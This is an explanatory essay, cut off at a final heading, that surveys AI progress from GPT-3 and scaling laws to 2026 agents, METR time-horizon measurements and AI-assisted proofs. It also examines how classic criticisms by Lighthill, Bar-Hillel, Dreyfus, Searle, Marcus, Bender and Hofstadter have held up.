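Ordinary text contains examples of many tasks. One page has a French sentence followed by its English translation, another has a sum followed by the answer, and a third has a description of a program followed by the code. A model that can translate, add or write code will predict these pages better than one that can't, so the same training to predict text rewards all three skills.

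A model could also reduce the loss by memorising the pages. But its capacity is limited, and a memorised sum doesn't help with a new one, whereas a method for adding takes up little capacity and works on sums that weren't in its training data. Training therefore tends to favour general methods, though it doesn't guarantee them. Models also memorise passages that recur often and pick up shallow cues, as BERT did with the word "not". A low loss alone doesn't show which of these a model has learned.

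Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model on general text and then trained a separate copy for each task on thousands of labelled examples, so each copy was again a narrow AI. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, could attempt a new task without any change to its 175 billion parameters. The prompt gave it a few solved examples, followed by a new question. Adding these examples raised its accuracy from 77% to 100% on two-digit addition and from 34% to 80% on three-digit addition.

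The developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17 of them, so the model was not looking up most of the answers. Although it solved only about a tenth of five-digit sums even when given examples, a user could give the same system a new task by describing it, which no chess program or expert system had allowed.

### Scaling laws and instructions

Developers had reason to expect bigger models to perform better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, given enough data, a language model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Their 70-billion-parameter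 model, trained on more text, outperformed a model four times its size that took about as much computing to train.

Even a 16% cut can matter a great deal in a long task, because small improvements in each step add up. If a calculation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes correctly 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes correctly 90% of the time. Scaling laws predict the average loss, not which skills will appear or when, but they gave developers much better grounds for buying more computers than Lighthill's chess programmers had. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022.

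A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained in two stages. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests and the model trained on those. Then people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and further training made highly ranked answers more likely. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. This training again required human labels, but one collection of them improved the model's behaviour on many tasks.

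### Practising on answers a computer can check

Human raters may prefer an answer that only looks right. Mathematics and programming allow a stricter method. Developers give a model a problem with a known answer and have it write out many attempts, including the intermediate working. A program checks each final answer, and training then makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for results instead of from examples to copy.

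The written working matters because a model does only a fixed amount of calculation per token. Writing down a partial result lets the model use it in the next step, and the model can also backtrack when it reaches a contradiction and try another route. Earlier language models often failed at problems with several steps because they had to produce the answer almost immediately. The training also gives the model a way to choose promising steps, which people had supplied in the programs Lighthill studied.

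OpenAI's first model of this type, o1, appeared in late 2024. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model was trained this way. It also reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year, and that gains like this came largely without bigger training runs.

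Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time these reasoning models arrived. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is harder to check. For example, nobody can quickly and automatically score a choice of research topic.

### Tools and long tasks

Developers extended multi-step work further by connecting models to other software. A program called an agent harness passes a request to the model, which returns a command, such as to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next command. To fix a bug, a model might read the code, run a test that fails, change a line and run the test again. The failed test gives the model information that its training could not have contained and a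 chance to correct its mistake. Harnesses also split large projects into pieces that a model can manage.

Agents have improved on real work as well as on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on its staff's use of coding agents, estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

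### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's staff estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, often by timing someone doing it. They then have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time required. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model works, which is often much less.

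The first five rows below come from METR (2026), which re-tested models on an enlarged set of tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is also METR's, as reported in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row comes from METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
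| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

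Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. On METR's older task set, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for o3, according to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, though other accounts put it nearer three. Either way, the 80% horizon grew several times over in well under a year. But Naam argues that on real work inside AI companies, success drops to 80% on tasks of only a few minutes.

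Part of the measured growth comes from changes to the test. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. With the new tasks, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This shortened the doubling time since the start of 2024 from 109 days to 89. At 89 days the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, whereas at the 196 days METR found for the whole period since 2019 it grows less than fourfold. In March 2026 METR made a further correction that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. None of these changes is nearly large enough to explain a rise from a few minutes to many hours.

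By then the test was almost too easy to measure the models. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that very long tasks were scarce and that their completion times were often guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so the apparent jump in early 2026 may be partly noise.

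### METR's reports of November 2026

On 20 November METR published its replacement for this test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) cites the update for a doubling time of three to four months since 2024, close to METR's earlier estimate.

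Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's caution about work that is hard to check, as does a test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's early December newsletter, *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.

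For METR's other November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

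According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research causes about 80% of the current speed-up. That estimate is much less certain than the speed-up itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

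### Mathematics, from test problems to open ones

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well, because a computer can check many answers and even whole proofs. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that take specialists hours or days, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and this left 43 in Tier 4. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, and it went on to solve the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

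The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the gain is not exactly 93 points. But even if half the original problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 10% of the rest. Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate the strongest models.

Open problems are a harder test than benchmark problems, whose answers are already known to the people who set them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the most famous open problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

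In November, the Navier–Stokes proof appeared correct to mathematicians but had not been fully vetted, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Credit for the proof is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI's answer followed the route he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already pursuing with the help of AI tools. Critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research, which the company denies. If Buckmaster is right about the route, the result is weaker evidence that a model can find a new approach, though it would still be impressive evidence that one can carry an approach through.

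On 20 November Alpöge announced that, working with Anthropic's model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. He released the proof as a library rather than an ordinary paper, with about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written out, it would fill more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

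If the Lean code runs successfully, each step of the proof follows from the last. IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts must also confirm that the code states the right conjecture and that the proof relies on no hidden assumptions. Both checks are far easier than reading the whole proof, because experts need to read only the final statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms used.

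The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematics library, endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Williams also describes the proof as independently verified and links to the Lean community's post. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

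The proof is therefore very probably correct, though recognition will take longer. Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which the reported endorsement does not mention. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize. Mathematicians still need an explanation they can follow, and Alpöge says he has not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

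It is harder to say how much Claude contributed to the discovery. By Alpöge's account, he steered the search for about six weeks, starting from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. Alpöge works for Anthropic and published the day after the company's shares began trading. Lean can confirm the theorem regardless of his motives, but not his account of how it was found.

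## Which criticisms of earlier AI still apply to language models?

Many early criticisms no longer apply. Some were about a mechanism that researchers have since replaced, such as hand-written rules. Others were about a task that machines couldn't do then but can now, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Some criticisms still apply in a changed form, because critics noticed a real weakness and language models have a similar one with a different cause. Searle's argument is about any possible program, so better performance doesn't affect it. Most critics made several claims, so some parts of a critique can still apply when others don't.

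### Search with learned guidance

The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described is a matter of arithmetic, so faster computers haven't removed it. In Go, a player often has about 250 legal moves, so looking only four turns ahead means nearly four billion positions. Programs still need guidance on which moves to consider, but that guidance now comes from a different source.

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program could ignore nearly all possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. At chess, it beat Stockfish, a leading program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

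Lighthill's criticism that people had to supply a program's guidance no longer applies to games, or to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Guidance is harder to learn where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Bar-Hillel's box and pen

In February 2026 a blogger asked Claude what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen". Claude chose a playpen or an animal pen, since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen (The Universe of Discourse, *Language models imply world models*, 2026). Bar-Hillel had thought no program could use that knowledge.

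Bar-Hillel's article was presumably in the training data, so the blogger tried a new question, "what suit was the king". Claude chose playing cards. When the blogger changed "suit" to "color", Claude favoured a chess piece. Told that the sentence came from German, it moved back towards cards, because German players call a suit *Farbe*, the word for colour. It also accepted a few readings that the blogger considers ungrammatical.

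A chat with one model is weak evidence, but larger tests support the same conclusion. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models a word in context and a list of dictionary senses to choose from. Specialised systems had scored about 79–83% on this task for years, and the best language models now score about 95%. Part of the gain comes from corrections to the test, as the researchers changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions. The task is also easier than translation because the possible senses are supplied. On the hardest items, the best models are still slightly worse than expert lexicographers at fine distinctions, although the experts often disagree with one another about them.

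Translation itself improved later than one might expect. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) still called ambiguous words an open problem, and cited a test in which the better commercial systems translated them correctly only 50–60% of the time. In one of its examples, a horse has a "blaze" between its eyes, meaning a white marking rather than a fire.

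*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how professional annotators judged translations of texts that the organisers had mostly chosen for their difficulty. Human translations reached the top-ranked group in only six of 15 language pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The human translations may not have been the best that professionals can produce, but the result still refutes Bar-Hillel's 1962 forecast that machine quality "will never approach" that of qualified people. His practical advice has lasted better, because the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages, and so a human editor is still worth having wherever an occasional error matters.

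Bar-Hillel also seems to have been right that nobody could write the universal encyclopedia by hand. Doug Lenat spent about forty years trying to describe everyday knowledge explicitly in a project called Cyc, and the blogger thinks most people still considered it hopeless when Lenat died in 2023. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) had already described the alternative of letting programs learn from large amounts of ordinary text. Bar-Hillel's objection no longer applies because this approach worked.

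The blogger goes further and argues that Claude probably has a model of much of the world, because it speaks coherently and coherent speech plausibly requires such a model. The weak point is the premise that coherent speech requires a world model, which the designers of the Winograd schemas also relied on.

### How machines beat the Winograd schemas

The only formal Winograd schema contest took place at a large AI conference in 2016. Because true schemas are hard to write, the organisers used 60 ordinary pronoun problems for the first round, most of them from existing texts. One sample problem, from a children's story, reads, "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." To win the $25,000 prize, a program had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within five points of human performance.

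In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report that six programs from four teams entered. The best score on the day was 48%, but unexpected punctuation in the input files had confused some of the programs, and the top score rose to 58% with corrected files. Guessing would probably have scored a little under half, because the pronoun in a problem like the donkey's has three candidates. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) had found that 21 people gave the intended answer on this sort of material 91% of the time.

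No program reached the second round, so none was tested on actual Winograd schemas. The organisers offered another contest in 2018, but only the first was ever held. The sponsor later withdrew and the prize lapsed, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted the challenge.

Most of the 2016 entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which was little use on new ones. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment by Arpit Sharma. His reasoning program solved 84.2% of the original schemas when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when an automatic parser prepared the sentences.

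Language models needed neither kind of preparation. The table gives scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected for the standard set of 273 schema sentences.

| Date | System | Further training on pronoun problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that look up knowledge | no | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model of an older design | no | 63.7% |
| early 2019 | GPT-2 | no | 70.7% |
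| May 2019 | BERT | yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT | yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | no | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored 92.1% on 143 of these sentences. Programs went from scoring slightly better than guessing to scoring nearly as well as people in under two years.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) distrusted the 90.1% result they produced in *WinoGrande* because they suspected that models were exploiting patterns too subtle for the problem writers to notice. In one of their examples, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks "because he found them exciting". A program can link "them" to the balls because loving and "exciting" are both positive, without using any information about how monkeys play.

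To make a harder test, the researchers paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new problems, then filtered out those with giveaways. They used a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers, trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, and looked for problems that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right. If classifiers that simple could find the answer, the problem probably contained a giveaway. The researchers discarded up to 500 of these problems, trained new classifiers, and repeated the process until few such problems were left. This reduced the set from about 47,000 problems to 12,282. People scored 94% on the remaining problems, and the best model scored 79.1%.

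The gap lasted about two years. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that a system from 2021 scored 91.3% and that GPT-4 later reached 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt. The filtered set also had flaws. In one problem, the solver must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, but the sentence has already said that a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths.

### Why the designers were not convinced

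"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" (2022) concluded that machines had beaten the challenge without acquiring common sense. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design the challenge, co-wrote the paper.

Some of their reasons concern the test. In 37 of the 273 sentences, an easy word association points to the answer. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "repaired" goes with "roof" more than with "tree". These sentences can't explain much of RoBERTa's 90.1% score, because even if it got all 37 right by association, it still got about 89% of the others right. A more serious problem is that existing models scored significantly lower when Yanai Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and removed other shortcuts. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for the choice.

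Their main reason would apply even to a perfect test. People use common sense to resolve these pronouns, and the designers had assumed that a machine would have to do the same. A model that resolves the pronoun correctly in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase might still be unable to use the same fact to plan how to load a van. The schemas also covered a small part of common sense, and only one involved reasoning about what someone else knows or believes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without improving machines' understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right. They found the defeat "sobering" because, unlike chess or Go, the test used something nearly everyone can do.

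They are right that a good score on pronouns doesn't establish common sense in general. But part of their evidence was narrower than their conclusion. Elazar's experiments concerned models trained specially for the task, as they acknowledge, and GPT-3 had no such training, although it may have seen the published schemas. They also suggested better tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both every day. When they wrote that common sense remained a major unsolved problem, they were describing the systems of 2022, and anyone who repeats the claim now needs newer evidence.

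### MYCIN's successors

McCarthy's specific complaints about MYCIN no longer apply to language models. Many medical texts explain that cholera kills through fluid loss, so a current model asked about the patient in his example would probably recommend replacing fluids as well as giving an antibiotic. It can also discuss when the patient might go home. If a disease is too new to be in its training data, a doctor can paste a description into the prompt.

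McCarthy's broader complaint, that such programs usually fail to detect their own limits, still applies to language models in a changed form. MYCIN failed when nobody had written the necessary rule, but it responded to an unfamiliar bacterium with "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew that something was missing. A language model has usually learned something relevant, and it can nearly always produce a fluent answer, whether or not what it has learned is enough. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that write confident summaries of books that don't exist, or answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. The newest models estimate their own chances of success better than older ones did, but not well enough for a user to rely on.

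In one way, it has become harder for people to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. MYCIN's users knew which infections it covered, but a language model's range has no such clear boundary. Its success on one problem is a poor guide to whether it will succeed on a similar one.

### Keeping track of what matters

The technical frame problem doesn't arise for language models, because they don't deduce everything from written statements. If a prompt describes someone painting a box red and moving it to the hall, the model's output will normally be that the box is still red, because things keep their colour when they move in most of the text it was trained on.

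The philosophers' version, about knowing which facts a new event affects without checking them all, is harder to dismiss. A transformer comes close to checking everything in the text it is given, because attention covers every earlier token and modern chips make this fast. But the model also has to give each token the right weight, so Dreyfus's point about relevance still applies.

Researchers at Apple tested this by adding irrelevant details to school word problems, as The Yale Review recounts. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The correct total is 190, because small kiwis still count, but a model that subtracts them gets 185. Every model they tested did substantially worse with such additions. They ran the tests in 2025 or earlier, and current models may handle these particular problems well.

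The same difficulty comes up in practice when models work on long tasks. A coding agent that changes one function needs to know what else in the program depends on it. Often it makes the change and runs the tests to see what broke, rather than working this out beforehand, much as Brooks's robots relied on their sensors. This works well when checking is quick and mistakes are easy to undo, but poorly when an action can't be reversed, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

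### Robots in 2026

Moravec compared machines with one-year-olds in their ability to see and move, and the two abilities have since improved at different rates. Models can now describe a photograph of a cluttered room, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Robots can walk over rough ground and recover from a shove, but they are much less skilled with their hands. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they hadn't seen in training, though they didn't always succeed at the first attempt. That October, another company, 1X, opened orders for a $20,000 household robot due for delivery in 2026. The company planned to have staff with headsets steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

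Moravec's paradox still holds, though for a narrower range of abilities than in 1988. His explanation has held up less well. He thought movement was hard to reproduce because evolution had spent so long perfecting it. That would make walking harder to reproduce than the use of human hands, since animals walked long before any of them had such hands, but robots became good at walking first.

A better explanation is that robots can get more practice at some tasks than others. Developers can let a simulated robot fall over millions of times, and what it learns transfers fairly well to a real one. Cloth, food and tangled cables are much harder to simulate accurately, and robots have no equivalent of the web from which to learn how hard to grip an egg. If this explanation is right, robots should get better at handling objects as companies collect more recordings of robots at work.

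### What became of Dreyfus's case

Neural networks support half of Dreyfus's case and weaken the other half. His criticism of hand-written knowledge has held up well, since AI advanced most after researchers stopped trying to list everything that might matter in a situation. For example, a language model can connect a jockey's quarrel to the outcome of a race without an engineer having programmed that connection.

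Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, apply Dreyfus's argument to a pair of sentences: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based program that translates one sentence at a time might well translate "duck" as the bird. A program that has learned which words occur together can use "football" to identify it as the movement. Dreyfus believed that people resolve such ambiguities by grasping the situation as a whole. Centrone and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of text provides a rough substitute for this, and that the success of language models counts against him "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", that is, judging by output alone.

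In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus also argued that people can tell what matters because they have bodies and needs, and move about in the world. This now looks wrong as a claim about skill in general. A model trained on text has no body, but it can explain how to get a sofa round a corner or why a child is crying.

Defenders of Dreyfus can answer that the people who wrote the text had bodies, and that the model relies on what they learned. *Jagged Intelligence* accepts that language captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds, but treats the models' strange and inconsistent errors as evidence that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike a person's. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than the original because it allows a machine to use knowledge that only a creature with a body could have gathered. Physical skill is a better case for Dreyfus,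 since reading about bicycles doesn't teach anyone to ride one. But if robots learn such skills through practice in simulators and with mechanical hands, then the skills require experience of movement but not a living body.

### Criticisms that better performance cannot answer

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the machine answers perfectly and argues that it still doesn't understand. His view therefore implies nothing about whether a language model will pass any given test. A pass is equally likely whether he is right or wrong, so neither a pass nor a failure should change anyone's confidence in his argument.

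Searle's Chinese room argument applies to neural networks as well as symbolic rules. In 1980 he imagined the man in the room opening and closing valves in water pipes that copied the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In principle the man could also run GPT-3 by hand. Each token would take roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions, or about 11,000 years of work at one per second. Dennett and other critics think our intuitions about a man with a rulebook are worthless for a process on this scale. Searle would answer that more steps of the same kind add no understanding.

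Settling whether language models understand language takes an argument about what understanding is. Someone who thinks that understanding a language means being able to use it already has reason to credit the models with a good deal of understanding. Studies of what happens inside a language model could matter to someone who ties understanding to internal models of the world, but not to Searle, who held that no program is sufficient for understanding, whatever its structure. The fluent program he had to imagine in 1980 now exists, which makes his question more urgent but gives neither side a new argument.

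McDermott's complaint about flattering names also still applies, since it was never about what programs could do. The field's own name was a matter of taste from the start. McCarthy wanted "artificial intelligence", while Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing". Developers now describe the text a model writes before its answer as "thinking". McDermott's remedy still works here, because replacing "thinking" with "intermediate text" shows how much of the case for the model's abilities depends on the word. When that case rests on a computer-checked proof, the new name doesn't weaken it, because the proof is valid whatever anyone calls the process that produced it.

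## How have criticisms of deep learning and language models aged?

Critics of deep learning usually tested real systems and published their questions, so anyone can ask a newer model the same questions. A correct answer may mean that the weakness is gone, or only that the question has become famous and is now in the training data. The most useful retests therefore change the questions.

### Marcus's ten complaints

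In *Deep Learning* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten problems with the method and suggested that it might be approaching a wall. He traced most of them to one weakness, that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples but badly on others. In a 1997 experiment, he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. When he gave them 15 (1111), they returned 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place.

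Language models got around this mainly by training on so much text that most everyday questions are close to some of it. Marcus had considered two similar remedies, widening the range of examples and learning without labels. He doubted that the first would help much with language or that the second would solve the problems on his list.

His complaints about language have aged worst. He thought that networks had no proper way to represent a clause inside a clause, and that they couldn't draw open-ended inferences, such as who is leaving whom in "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". He also thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and as far as he knew, nobody had tried using it for them. Current chatbots routinely handle such questions, including newly invented ones.

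The complaint that deep learning needs too much data is now half right. Marcus made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21, to show that a person can use a new word after hearing one definition. Language models can do that too if the definition is in the prompt, but only after training on trillions of words, far more than any child hears.

Two other complaints are harder to judge. Marcus argued that networks learn correlations, not causes. For example, taller children know more words, but growing taller doesn't teach anyone vocabulary. A current model can explain this, but its training data includes so much writing about causes that the explanation doesn't show it could find an unfamiliar cause from data. He also argued that deep learning presumes a stable world. A model that searches the web can keep up with the news, but this doesn't make it good at predicting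 an economy unlike any in its training data.

The other four complaints still apply to some extent. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer or fully trust that answer, and engineers can't guarantee how the model will behave in new conditions. Marcus also complained that what systems learned transferred poorly to slightly different situations. An Atari-playing system failed when researchers moved its paddle up or down the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Models are much harder to mislead now, but irrelevant details still cause some errors.

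Deep learning has not hit the wall Marcus suspected. But he also said it should be one tool among many, and today's agents do rely on ordinary programs and proof checkers for part of their work.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is normally about something outside language.

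In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates that speaker, and it manages small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can get away with replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when she is chased by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give her useful advice.

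In December 2019 Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They tried again with a prompt in which a survival expert gives the answer. None of the first five completions would have helped, and one recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running faster to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers included seven, six and ten, but not eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

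GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, disproved that last claim within months by adding two-digit numbers correctly. Current models also give sensible advice about bears. These models learned from web text, which includes a great deal about bears, sticks and arithmetic, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

Bender and Koller made a riskier claim than Searle. They said that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Today's models can't show whether that claim, or Browning and LeCun's claim about language alone, is right, because most are also trained on images, human ratings and the results of checking their answers.

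### Questions with no sensible answer

In 2022 Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, and Hofstadter published the results in The Economist. GPT-3 gave a date for the second time Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, and it gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

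Other users pointed out that nothing in these prompts suggested that GPT-3 could reject a question. A model that continues text tends to continue a list of questions and answers with another answer. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommended telling GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" when a question was nonsense. With a similar prompt, GPT-3 replied that countries cannot be transported, but it still gave the same time for walking across the Channel.

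Ernest Davis tried the "yo be real" prompt on his own questions. GPT-3 correctly answered "yo be real" when he asked for the name of the Prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it also answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's license. The prompt had made GPT-3 more likely to decline questions, but not good at telling which ones it should answer.

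According to a comment on the LessWrong post, the models behind ChatGPT and Bing apparently got Hofstadter's examples right but still often made things up, possibly because developers had patched those particular questions. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, a critic noted that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label data, and retried questions that GPT-3 had failed two months earlier. But repeating the same questions can't distinguish a patch from a general improvement, so a tester has to make up new questions of the same kind.

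### Chollet's grids

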